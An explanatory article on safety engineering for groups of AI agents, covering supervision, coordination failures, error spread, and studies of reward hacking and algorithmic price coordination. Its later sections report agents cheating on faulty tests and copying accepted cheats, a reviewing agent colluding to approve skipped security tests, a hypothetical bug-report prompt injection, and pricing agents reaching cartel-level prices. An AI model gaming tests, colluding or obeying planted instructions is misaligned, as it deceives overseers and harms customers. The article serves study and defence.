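# Safety engineering for coordinated groups of AI agents under human supervision

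## What a group of AI agents is, and what it means to supervise one

An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, which lets it pursue a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. A multi-agent system is several agents whose actions affect one another because they exchange messages or work on the same files, accounts or machines. Journalists often call such a group a swarm. Companies use these groups to write software, respond to computer faults and do office work. In *What is an "AI swarm"*, CBS News gives the example of hospital agents that fetch patient records and coordinate admissions.

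Safety engineering for agent groups means limiting what the agents can reach, watching what they do, keeping people able to correct and stop them, and producing evidence that these measures are good enough. The subject drew wide attention after July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It also bears on the political question of whether developers should pause or slow the building of stronger AI, or whether good engineering makes that unnecessary.

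### From a model to an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It cannot edit a file, run a test or remember yesterday's session, as *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out. The harness, which is ordinary software, adds these abilities. It describes the current state to the model, checks the model's output for tool requests, runs the tools and feeds back the results, repeating these steps until the task is done.

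*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop in three equations. At step *t* the agent has a history *h* of everything it has done and seen. It picks an action *a* = π(*h*), where π is the agent's decision rule, in practice the language model. The environment returns an observation *o* = E(*a*), and the harness adds the pair (*a*, *o*) to the history before the next step. When the history is longer than the model can take in at once, some of it drops out. Besides the model, an agent's next action therefore depends on the text it receives and the tools it can use, both of which an engineer can change.

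People use the word "harness" loosely. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) proposes a test with four conditions. The software must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation. It must give the model tools that can perceive and change something outside it. It must manage what enters and leaves the model's context. And it must include at least one control that works even if the model ignores its instructions. The last condition matters most for safety. Blocking an agent's connection to the customer database would meet it, but instructing the agent to leave the database alone would not. A single agent can have a harness under this definition.

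Chain of thought is the written reasoning that many models produce before they act or answer. It improves their performance and gives people and programs something to review, as the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. Reward hacking is scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes a robot arm whose camera-based score went up whenever an object appeared in its grasping area, so the score measured whether the arm looked successful. A coding agent that is scored on passing tests and can edit them could likewise raise its score by changing the tests.

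### Why firms connect agents

Agents affect one another mainly through message channels and shared memory. A message channel carries one agent's output to a known recipient as input. Shared memory is a store that several agents read and write, such as a notes file or a task board. Any agent with access may pick up a note left there, possibly days later. Many groups also have an orchestrator, an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results.

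People usually use a group of agents to split a large job, explore several approaches at once and have the agents check each other's work. The measured benefit varies by task. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with groups in 260 configurations, giving both equal tools, prompts and computing budgets. On financial analysis, groups with an orchestrator scored 0.631 on average, about 81% higher than a lone agent's 0.349. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, every kind of group did 39% to 70% worse, because the steps had to happen in order and the agents used their budget on messages to each other. On real software bugs, the groups did 2% to 15% worse. The models dated from 2025, so the sizes of these effects are out of date. The cause of the losses should remain relevant for longer, because an agent in a group sees only what the others put in their messages instead of the whole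 history available to a lone agent.

Software firms probably still use several agents for throughput. The experiment divided one bug among several agents, but a firm has hundreds of separate jobs waiting and wants them done at the same time. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026), from November, says that firms increasingly put several coding agents on one system for building and releasing software, or several incident-response agents on one queue of trouble tickets. It also says that operators in these deployments tell each agent which resources are its responsibility, but the platform does not enforce the assignment.

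### Who talks to whom, and what a supervisor can see

In the simplest arrangement, the agents are independent. Each works alone and passes its result to a program that joins the results. The agents don't communicate, so a supervisor can read each agent's log separately without missing any conversation. But in the version Kim and colleagues tested, the program joined the results without comparing them, so nothing in the system would detect a conflict between two results.

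When a group has a central orchestrator, all requests pass through it, which makes it possible to log and monitor the whole group, as *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025) observes. *InconLens* (2026), which presents a tool for diagnosing agents' behaviour, adds that the orchestrator's messages provide a compact summary of progress. This summary is useful to a human with little time, but it lacks anything a worker left out or the orchestrator misread. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) calls the orchestrator a critical single point of failure.

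In a peer group, any agent may message any other, without a central orchestrator. Twenty peers have 190 channels between them, whereas twenty agents connected only to an orchestrator have twenty. Peers' decisions form gradually across many conversations, so there may be no single message in which the group made a decision. A hierarchy places orchestrators under other orchestrators, with tasks passed down and results passed up. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes hierarchy as the easiest of the common patterns to fit into existing governance, because it makes clear which agent was responsible for what, and describes peer groups as harder to audit. However, each layer added to a hierarchy puts another summary between the supervisor and the work.

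An orchestrator gives a supervisor one place to look, but it does not reduce the traffic between agents. Kim and colleagues measured coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, at 263% for peers, 285% for a central orchestrator, and 515% for a mixture of the two.

The diagram also isn't enough to tell whether a group is safe. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) reports experiments on artificial tasks that separately varied message routing, permissions and the execution of actions. It recommends keeping separate records of which messages arrive, which authorizations pass, what the agents propose and what the tools actually carry out. A supervisor with a perfect record of the conversation has only the messages and perhaps the proposals.

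### A software team of agents

A company that sells health devices online might run its software work with one orchestrator, twenty coding agents, one reviewing agent and one human supervisor. The orchestrator splits the list of wanted changes into tasks and hands them out. Each coding agent works on its own copy of the code, runs the tests and submits a proposed change. The reviewing agent reads the proposal and approves it or sends it back. The human sees the orchestrator's summary and the reviewing agent's verdicts, and can open any log. The human also approves what goes to customers and can stop the group.

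This is formally a central arrangement, but the coding agents also share a code base, a test system and a notes file, so they can affect one another without sending direct messages. If each coding agent finishes six changes a day, the human has 120 to approve, which leaves four minutes for each in an eight-hour day.

### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that laws and standards use "oversight" and "control" so loosely that it is often unclear whether a human is supervising a group of agents. They use "supervision" to cover both. Control takes place beforehand or in real time, at the level of operations, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place afterwards or works at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people incentives to avoid future ones.

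In the software team, a harness that blocks the coding agents from the customer database is control, and so is the human's approval if the release waits for it. Reading the logs each week is oversight, and so is a board decision about which products the agents may work on. The distinction depends on more than timing. Manheim and Homewood count red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before release to find its weaknesses, as oversight, because a weakness that has been found still needs a control to fix it. Similarly, an alarm in the software team is useful only if someone can then halt the release.

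Some cases depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. The reviewing agent, like a quality inspector on a production line, can be described as part of the system or as an outside check on it. Manheim and Homewood accept either description but want managers to write down which one they mean, which risk the method addresses and how it can fail. The definition of control also varies between documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, which includes some of what Manheim and Homewood call oversight.

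In their account, live human supervision requires that the person understand what the system is doing and have time to act before the harm happens. Their example of a case that fails the first condition is code, which is a problem for the software team. They argue that watching a language model change a complex program in real time is not meaningful supervision, because even the program's own developers often miss the effects of a change. They add that tests or formal proofs can give some assurance. Having only four minutes per change makes supervision harder still. The approval step would then be close to a formality, even though the organisation chart shows it as a control, and the company would have to show otherwise.

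### Safety, security and alignment

A supervisor also needs to know what kinds of failure to look for. A group is safe if it causes no unacceptable harm, secure if it withstands attackers, and aligned if its agents pursue what people intend. These properties often occur together, but a group can lack any one of them and still have the other two.

In *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, Wu and Gong (2026) present an invented scenario based on their work at the software company Atlassian. A research department has a secret project called Titan, and its agent routinely notes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. The marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and drafts an email to customers about the fix. Nobody attacked either agent, and both did what their departments wanted. The secret gets out because the confidentiality of the name Titan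 was recorded only in the research department. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) makes the general point that information can leak between agents in normal operation, without a malicious actor.

Conversely, a badly aligned agent may be safe enough for a particular job if its tools cannot do serious damage, which is why engineers put so much effort into limiting access.

### Why agents that pass their own tests can make an unsafe group

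Suppose the health-device company asks one coding agent to build a page where delivery partners can see purchases by customer number, without names. It asks another to add a lookup on the same site that turns a customer number into a name, so that partners can address parcels. Both changes are permitted and pass their tests, and the reviewing agent finds nothing wrong with either. Once both are live, any partner can combine the two to see who bought a blood pressure monitor.

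Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested a deliberate version of this. They divided similar data among several agents, so that one held names, another purchases and a third insurance claims, and let a hostile agent question them in turn. Together, the answers could reveal that a customer with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. When the defending agents relied only on ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the hostile agent got the sensitive fact in more than 60% of cases. The researchers had given it a correct plan of questions, so the figure is closer to an upper limit than to an expected rate. In the software team, two tasks on the same list are enough to create the exposure without a hostile agent.

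*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that testing agents one by one cannot rule out dangers that arise only when they interact. Its example is a sender that transmits one number and stops, and a receiver that runs a dangerous program only if it gets a particular number. Alone, the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a message, so each is safe on every input. Paired, they are unsafe exactly when the numbers match. So no list of approved agents can identify exactly the safe pairs. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four would have to be on the list. But the list would then also approve sender 1 with receiver 1, which is a dangerous pair.

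The receiver is contrived, and a tester who could read its code would object to it at once, so the proof gives no estimate of how often real groups fail. It does show that the group itself needs to be checked. This is possible in principle if memory, message size and running time are all finite, but the work grows fast with the number of agents. If one agent can be in *N* states, *n* agents can be in up to *N*ⁿ combinations of states.

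Franco and Gershenson also explain that a monitor is limited by what it can compute when the pieces of a harmful result come together inside one agent, but by what it can observe when different agents hold the pieces. In the second case, even a perfect judge will approve each piece. Wu and Gong reach the same conclusion about Titan. A checker that has only the marketing department's facts receives the same email whether or not the project is secret, so no amount of intelligence will help it.

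A reviewer who read the two changes to the partner site side by side would have a fair chance of noticing the problem. But 120 changes a day make 7,140 pairs, and checking every pair could still miss failures that depend on three changes together. Comparison can be necessary even with a single agent. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Each offer of a free slot is harmless on its own, but if the assistant offers different slots when a busy block is a confidential interview, the offers can reveal the interview. They prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of these leaks. An engineer who wants to catch them has to compare runs or accept false alarms.

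## Coordination failures among agents that are trying to do the task

Two coding agents at the health-device company could break the website even if each does its own job well. One renames a field in the customer database from "phone" to "mobile" and updates all the code in its copy. The other, working from an older copy, adds text-message reminders that get the customer's number from the "phone" field. Both changes pass their tests, but once both are live, the reminders fail to send. This is a coordination failure, meaning harm or error that arises from how agents interact, even when each would do acceptably alone.

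Other problems can look like coordination failures. A model may be too weak for its part of the work. In *MASLab* (2025), a comparison of multi-agent designs, one design required the model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format, and a small model often got the format wrong. Formatting accounted for 57% of that design's errors on a set of maths problems, and a better model would probably avoid most of those formatting errors. The instructions may also be wrong. If a manager asks for the wrong page, an agent working alone will build the wrong page too. Agents may also break the rules deliberately, including by copying another agent's cheating, but then they are no longer trying to do the task as intended.

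A rough way to tell these apart is to give the whole job to one capable agent that can see everything. If it succeeds where the group failed, the interaction is the likely cause. Real failures often have several causes, so the classification in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (October 2026) allows more than one label per failure.

### The kinds of failure that researchers have recorded

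Much of the later work starts from MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They built it from traces, which are complete records of what the agents wrote and did during a run and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six experts worked on the annotation, starting with over 150 traces from five systems and no fixed list of categories. They noted what went wrong and grouped their notes until new traces showed no new kinds of failure.

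Three annotators then labelled the same five traces with the draft list and barely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. They rewrote the definitions and tried again on two new batches of five traces, scoring 0.92 and 0.84. The commonly cited figure of 0.88 is the average of those two scores, so it is based on only ten traces. The researchers used OpenAI's o1 model to annotate the rest of the collection, and it agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.77.

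The version of April 2025, with just over 200 traces, divides the failures like this:

| Group | Failure modes and their share of all failures | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Repeating steps (17.1%); not following the task (11.0%); not recognising that the task is finished (9.8%); losing the conversation history (3.3%); not keeping to the assigned role (0.5%) | 41.8% |
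| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (14.0%); guessing instead of asking (11.7%); drifting off the task (7.2%); restarting the conversation (2.3%); withholding information (1.7%); ignoring another agent's input (0.2%) | 36.9% |
| Verification | Stopping too early (7.8%); missing or incomplete checks (6.8%); incorrect checks (6.7%) | 21.3% |

One trace in the specification group comes from ChatDev, a simulated software company made of agents. A user asked it for a standard version of the word game Wordle with a daily five-letter word, and it delivered a game with a small fixed list of words. When the researchers made the request more explicit, asking for a new random word each day and no fixed list, ChatDev still used a fixed list.

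In a trace from the misalignment group, a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username was a phone number, but tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the logins kept failing even though the two agents together had the information they needed to solve the problem.

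The verification example is a chess program, again from ChatDev, that passed every round of review but accepted illegal moves. The reviewing agent had checked things like whether the code compiled and had comments, but not whether the program followed the rules of chess.

In the October 2025 version, Cemri and colleagues extended the collection to 1,642 traces, and the group shares changed to 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%. Later papers often still quote the older shares. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) does so, and also argues that MAST mainly covers design faults, such as ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles, and that silent failures need their own category.

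The shares do not measure how much failure comes from using several agents, because a lone agent can also repeat a step, stop too early or act against its own reasoning. Only withholding information and ignoring another agent's input require a second agent by definition, and together they make up less than 2% of the April failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) adds up the first two groups and attributes 79% of failures to specification and coordination rather than to the model. The labels alone can't establish that, since a lone agent with the same model might have failed in the same way. The paper also describes failure rates of 41% to 87% as rates "in production", but the figures come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and the systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3.

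Their main criticism of MAST is fairer. The taxonomy doesn't let an engineer predict which of the fourteen failure modes a given design will show. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to make such predictions for five ways of coordinating agents, and tested them on 100 prediction-market questions using the same model and tools. Three of their five predictions about the pattern of forecasting errors were right about the direction, but the differences between pairs of designs were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

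### How errors multiply

Suppose a job passes through twenty hand-offs and each must succeed. If each is 99% reliable and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If each is 95% reliable, the chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For the whole chain to be 95% reliable, each hand-off must be about 99.74% reliable.

If a check after every hand-off catches and corrects four out of five errors, the success rate of each hand-off rises from 95% to 99%, and that of the whole chain rises from 36% to 82%. This assumes that the check misses errors at random. A reviewing agent that runs on the same model as the coding agents may well share their blind spots and miss the same kind of error every time.

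*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents and found that failure increases more than proportionally with task length. Only two of the papers focused mainly on coordination between agents, so most of the evidence concerns long tasks in general.

Not every job has to be done as a chain of steps. The current version of the Google study by Kim and colleagues covers 260 configurations on six benchmarks, and the often-cited figure of 180 comes from four of them. Groups of agents did much better than a single agent on financial analysis because the work splits naturally. One agent could research regulation and news, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, without waiting for each other. Groups did worse in Minecraft because the work was hard to divide usefully. To craft a wall, a lone agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials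 and crafted the item. In a group with an orchestrator, one agent was given the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, but only the third did anything necessary.

Across all six benchmarks, using several agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3%. Groups tended to do worse where a lone agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks. That threshold may not hold for current agents, partly because the study limited each trial to about 4,800 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), which left little room for messages.

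The study's figures for "error amplification" are 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers and 4.4 for groups in which a central orchestrator validates the results, against 1.0 for a lone agent. These cannot be ratios of failure rates, because lone agents failed 53.4% of the tasks and nothing can fail 17 times as often as that. Independent agents failed 63.0%, about 1.2 times as often, and Kim and colleagues put this task-level ratio at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) nonetheless sets 17.2 and 4.4 beside a formula for how much more often a group fails than one agent does, which makes them easy to misread.

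They define the larger figures as the extra computation caused by coordination failures, estimated from the text in the traces. Even this definition is hard to reconcile with their other results, because the independent agents took only 58% more turns than a lone agent and, by the study's own count, had no coordination failures. It is safer to read the figures as a ranking of how well each design catches errors. Amplification by itself had no statistically detectable effect on success after the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

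### How one false statement spreads

Multiplication treats each error as a separate event, but agents in a group also reuse each other's statements, so one error can spread to all of them. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Spark to Fire* on six popular frameworks for building agent groups. They put one plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. At each step they measured the share of agents that relied on the notice, not counting any that mentioned it only to reject it.

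In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the error, even in groups with a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. In a chain, the error moved forward one agent at a time. In groups with a central orchestrator, it spread to the workers once the orchestrator accepted it. Where all agents read each other's messages, it took at most three steps to spread.

Errors spread easily in this set-up because models are trained to follow their instructions. When the researchers instead put a plain false claim into an ordinary message, it seldom reached the final product, although in one setting it did in 46.7% of runs. In two frameworks with a central orchestrator, an error that started with the orchestrator infected every agent, while one that started with a worker had infection rates of 15.9% and 9.7%.

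Xie and colleagues describe the process with a model like those used for epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the error in round *t*. Then

*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)·*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·*s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over the agents whose messages *i* reads. β is the chance that one such agent passes the error on in a round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it again. In the groups of peers, the best fit for β was 0.37. An agent that reads one infected peer therefore has a 37% chance of picking up the error in the next round, and one that reads three has a chance of 1 − 0.63³, or about 75%. The fitted values of δ lay between 0 and 0.025 for every arrangement, which means that agents almost never corrected the error once they had accepted it.

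An error should initially grow if β·ρ(*A*) is greater than δ, where ρ(*A*), the spectral radius of the communication network, measures how strongly messages feed back through it. For *n* agents that all read each other, ρ(*A*) is *n* − 1, so adding peers makes growth more likely. For a strictly one-way chain, ρ(*A*) is zero, even though an error can still travel from the first agent to the last. The rule is therefore useful as a warning about feedback, but it can't be used to certify a design as safe. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic.

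A late correction also leaves more work to undo. In one test, the group had produced 1.0 round of contaminated work when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. Some of that increase is built into the measure, which counts work done before the correction. Still, the result shows why a supervisor may need to roll back earlier work as well as fix the original statement.

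### When each agent keeps its own rules and the company's rule fails

Agents can fail to coordinate even when none of them says anything false. Suppose a company lets several customer-service agents each grant a customer a small credit, and caps the total. Each agent can stay within its own limit while the credits together exceed the cap.

*EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, October 2026) lists thirteen such interaction risks and simulates workflows for five of them. It counts a failure as an interaction failure only if the record shows where the agents interacted, how the interaction contributed to the failure, which company rule was broken, and which steps prove it. The study tested ten models from seven vendors, including GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in 1,158 runs, of which 1,020 were the main tests.

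| Simulated workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several service agents compensate one customer | The total exceeds the cap | 47 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
| A reviewer investigates an incident that a powerful vice-president wrongly blames on a vendor | The public report blames the vendor | 20% of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| Agents pass on the status of a discount request | The email to the customer misstates that status | 38 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
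| A specialist answers a request that another agent relays | Restricted information reaches someone without permission | 70 of 90 | 0 of 20 |
| An agent assigns a contract for review | It bypasses the reviewer who has the relevant policy | 149 of 240 | 0 of 20 |

The discount workflow shows how small each change can be. In one run, a finance manager said in a meeting that he personally leaned towards an 18% discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. A later summary left out that this was only his inclination. The request was recorded as reviewed in the sales database, and the customer was told by email that the discount had been approved. Across the workflow, later steps caught 60 of 96 such errors before they reached the customer.

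The vendor result resembles the familiar human tendency to defer to superiors. When the same false claim came from an intern instead of the vice-president, the report blamed the vendor in only 1.7% of runs. Reviewers who faced the vice-president also opened fewer evidence records. In a smaller test of 48 runs, power over the reviewer raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, though with so few runs this could still be chance (p = 0.07). The job title alone did not raise the error rate.

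Better models would partly solve this problem. GPT-5.6 Terra broke the compensation cap in two of its six runs, while five of the ten models broke it in all six. But no model was safest on every risk, and Terra still disclosed restricted information in two thirds of its runs. The specialist agent in that workflow had a channel for asking what the requester was allowed to see, but no model used it for that purpose in any of the 90 runs. A more careful agent could have asked, though the workflow also contributed to the failure by making the check optional.

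The researchers designed these workflows to provoke the failures, so the rates do not measure how often real companies suffer them. The same pattern also appeared when Ma and colleagues ran an auditing agent on 100 traces from the MAST collection. The agent repeatedly found later agents treating an earlier agent's error or open question as established fact.

### What the remedies fixed and what they cost

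The easiest remedy is to make roles clearer. When Cemri and colleagues rewrote the role descriptions in ChatDev, its success rate rose by 9.4% with the same model and user request. Adding a review step that compared the program with the purpose of the task, on top of the existing code checks, raised success by 15.6 percentage points but required an extra round of model work. These gains are good evidence that part of the problem was the group's design. But neither change removed all the failure modes, and the researchers concluded that reliable groups need deeper changes in how agents are organised.

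Kim and colleagues found that validation by an orchestrator cut the rate of omitted context from a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2% down to 8.3%, and the rate of logical contradictions from 12.3% to 18.7% down to 9.1%. But because of coordination overhead, a group with an orchestrator got only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as a lone agent. Its overall success rate was 46.3%, compared with 37.0% for independent agents and 46.6% for a lone agent, so on average validation mainly repaired the damage from dividing the work. Also letting the workers communicate directly raised the rate of coordination failures from 1.8% to 12.4%.

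Xie and colleagues check the messages themselves, using software that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. It passes on claims that the record supports, sends back claims that contradict it, and either labels the rest as uncertain or looks for evidence. With plain false claims, this kept 92.5% to 100% of final products clean in the three frameworks they tested, compared with 73% to 100% when agents reread their own messages. The gap was much wider for false claims written to be convincing.

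Averaged over all conditions, the fastest setting kept 89% of products clean and used about 21,000 tokens and 150 seconds for each usable result. The strictest kept 94% clean but used about 58,000 tokens and 218 seconds. The software also needs a reliable source to check against, so the researchers built their own knowledge base, and it needs the ability to block messages. When the researchers left detection on but removed blocking, only 3.1% of products stayed clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

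Checks on shared state are meant to catch cases where each agent acts correctly but the combined result is wrong. For the restricted information, Ma and colleagues made the workflow pass along the original requester's permissions with each request. For the vendor report, they required an independent review of the evidence before anything entered the official record. After they repaired all five workflows, the original failures recurred in 3 of 100 new runs, all three with the same model implementation, and the workflows still completed most tasks properly. In the contract test, the repaired workflow escalated all twenty contracts, but every one had a defect, so the test doesn't show whether the workflow would also escalate sound contracts.

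In the health-device company, the equivalent would be to combine each change with all the others and rerun the tests before release. That would catch the renamed phone field if a test covers the reminders. If one combined test takes ten minutes, testing 120 changes one at a time takes twenty hours, which is too long for a daily release. Testing them in batches of ten takes two hours, but each failed test then leaves ten changes to search through. The company would also have to keep checking for problems after making the fixes. New audits of the repaired EAIR workflows produced 30 findings beyond the failures the researchers had set out to repair. Of these, 14 were related interaction risks and 14 were ordinary operational faults.

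## How agents spread bad behaviour and collude

Suppose one coding agent at the health-device company skips the security tests to finish sooner, and a week later half the team is skipping them. The others may have imitated the first agent after seeing its work. Or the first agent may have told them to skip the tests, and they obeyed. An outsider may have sent in a bug report containing a prompt injection, which is a planted instruction, telling every agent that reads it to skip the tests and copy the instruction into its own notes. Or the coding agents and the reviewing agent may be colluding, which means cooperating against the interests or instructions of the people they work for. The coding agents skip the tests, the reviewing agent approves the work anyway, and all of them finish more tasks.

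The company needs to know which explanation is right, because a filter on bug reports won't stop agents from copying each other, and hiding bad examples won't stop an outsider. An engineer can find out by rerunning the group with one thing changed.

| Explanation | Test, and the result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Leave the peer's example in view but remove any request to follow it. The behaviour continues. |
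| Obedience to a peer | Remove the example, keep the request, and vary what it asks for. The behaviour changes with the request. |
| Planted instruction | Trace the wording back through messages and files. It comes from someone with no right to instruct the group, and deleting it stops the spread. |
| Collusion | Tell each agent that the others will not cooperate. The behaviour stops, and while it lasted it harmed the people the agents work for or broke their instructions. |

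More than one explanation can hold at once. A planted instruction may spread because agents obey their peers, for example.

### Pricing programs that exchange no messages

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether pricing programs would raise prices together without communicating. Lee set up artificial markets with four sellers, each run by a cheap model from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) or DeepSeek. Lee instructed each model to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination. In each of 200 rounds, the models saw everyone's recent prices and set new prices. Each unit cost 1.00 to supply. Competing sellers would charge about 1.33, and a cartel would charge 2.05.

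Lee measures the outcome as (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ), where π is the sellers' average profit, πᴺ their profit under competition and πᴹ their profit as a cartel. This index is 0 for competition and 1 for a cartel. Markets with four Claude sellers averaged 0.79, those with four Gemini sellers 0.72, and those with four DeepSeek sellers 0.24. Markets with four GPT sellers averaged −0.15, mostly because their prices drifted so high that customers left.

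No seller received a message, so obedience and planted instructions can't explain the result. Imitation explains part of it, since the models adjusted to their rivals' prices in the first thirty rounds. But it can't explain the high starting prices, because every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50 before seeing any other price.

These markets fail both parts of the test for collusion. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34, so an understanding between sellers would normally last only if the others punished such cuts. Lee notes that earlier pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error did punish them. The Gemini and Claude sellers mostly did not; once prices had settled, they answered a new undercut with a cut of their own only 22% and 18% of the time, respectively. Their high prices therefore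 did not depend much on the others' cooperation. The agents also followed their instructions, and their owners profited.

Customers nevertheless paid roughly what a cartel would have charged. Competition law may not cover this, because it generally requires an agreement. A supervisor who compared the agents' behaviour with their instructions would find nothing wrong, so someone has to monitor the prices to catch it. There is some evidence of a similar effect outside the laboratory. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both firms in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

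### How cheating spreads by example

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on imitation, from 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered all the experiments, fixing the design and analysis before running them. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code just to satisfy them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem. In teams, agents could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labelled accepted if the code had passed the visible tests and rejected if not.

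When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the gap between lone agents and teams has a cause other than contagion. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Another experiment measured contagion better by varying only the number of accepted cheats in the record. The share of GPT-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% with no accepted cheat in view to 86% with one. It rose from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases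 where it could see an accepted cheat.

This behaviour meets the criterion for imitation. About as many agents cheated when the cheating teammate also recommended the cheat in the team chat (53 of 84) as when it said nothing (54 of 84).

Rejecting the cheat reduced copying, but many agents still copied it. The odds that an agent copied a cheat were about 22 times as high when the record labelled it accepted as when the label was rejected, reversed or missing. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would work better.

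Cheating carried over to new problems, though mainly within one conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% versus 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may remove much of the effect.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and nothing was labelled. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on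 the task.

Warnings worked best when they came before the record accepted a cheat. After an honest teammate warned them in the chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had already accepted. Honest agents also need a way to act on what they find. The technology site tbreak reports on a Google DeepMind experiment in which research agents had solved 37 problems honestly before one found a way to fool the automatic grader. The cheat spread through a shared library and helped clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents audited the fakes, warned others or filed complaints, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

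Because Vaid changed one feature at a time, the experiments are good evidence that seeing an accepted cheat causes more cheating. They can't show how often this happens in a company's own systems. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and honest work always failed because of the faulty test, which is unusual in real projects. All the tasks were programming problems. One model, GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for 16,129 of the 20,111 agents. That total counts each agent once per round, so the 9,167 agents in the network experiment were 2,292 agents over four rounds.

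Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found a different ranking of models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained small open models until the models cheated, then showed the resulting code to other agents as reference. With ten such examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed at first and could retry after seeing the test results, it cheated in 25% of those cases. A company can't assume that a model that resisted cheating in one experiment will resist it elsewhere.

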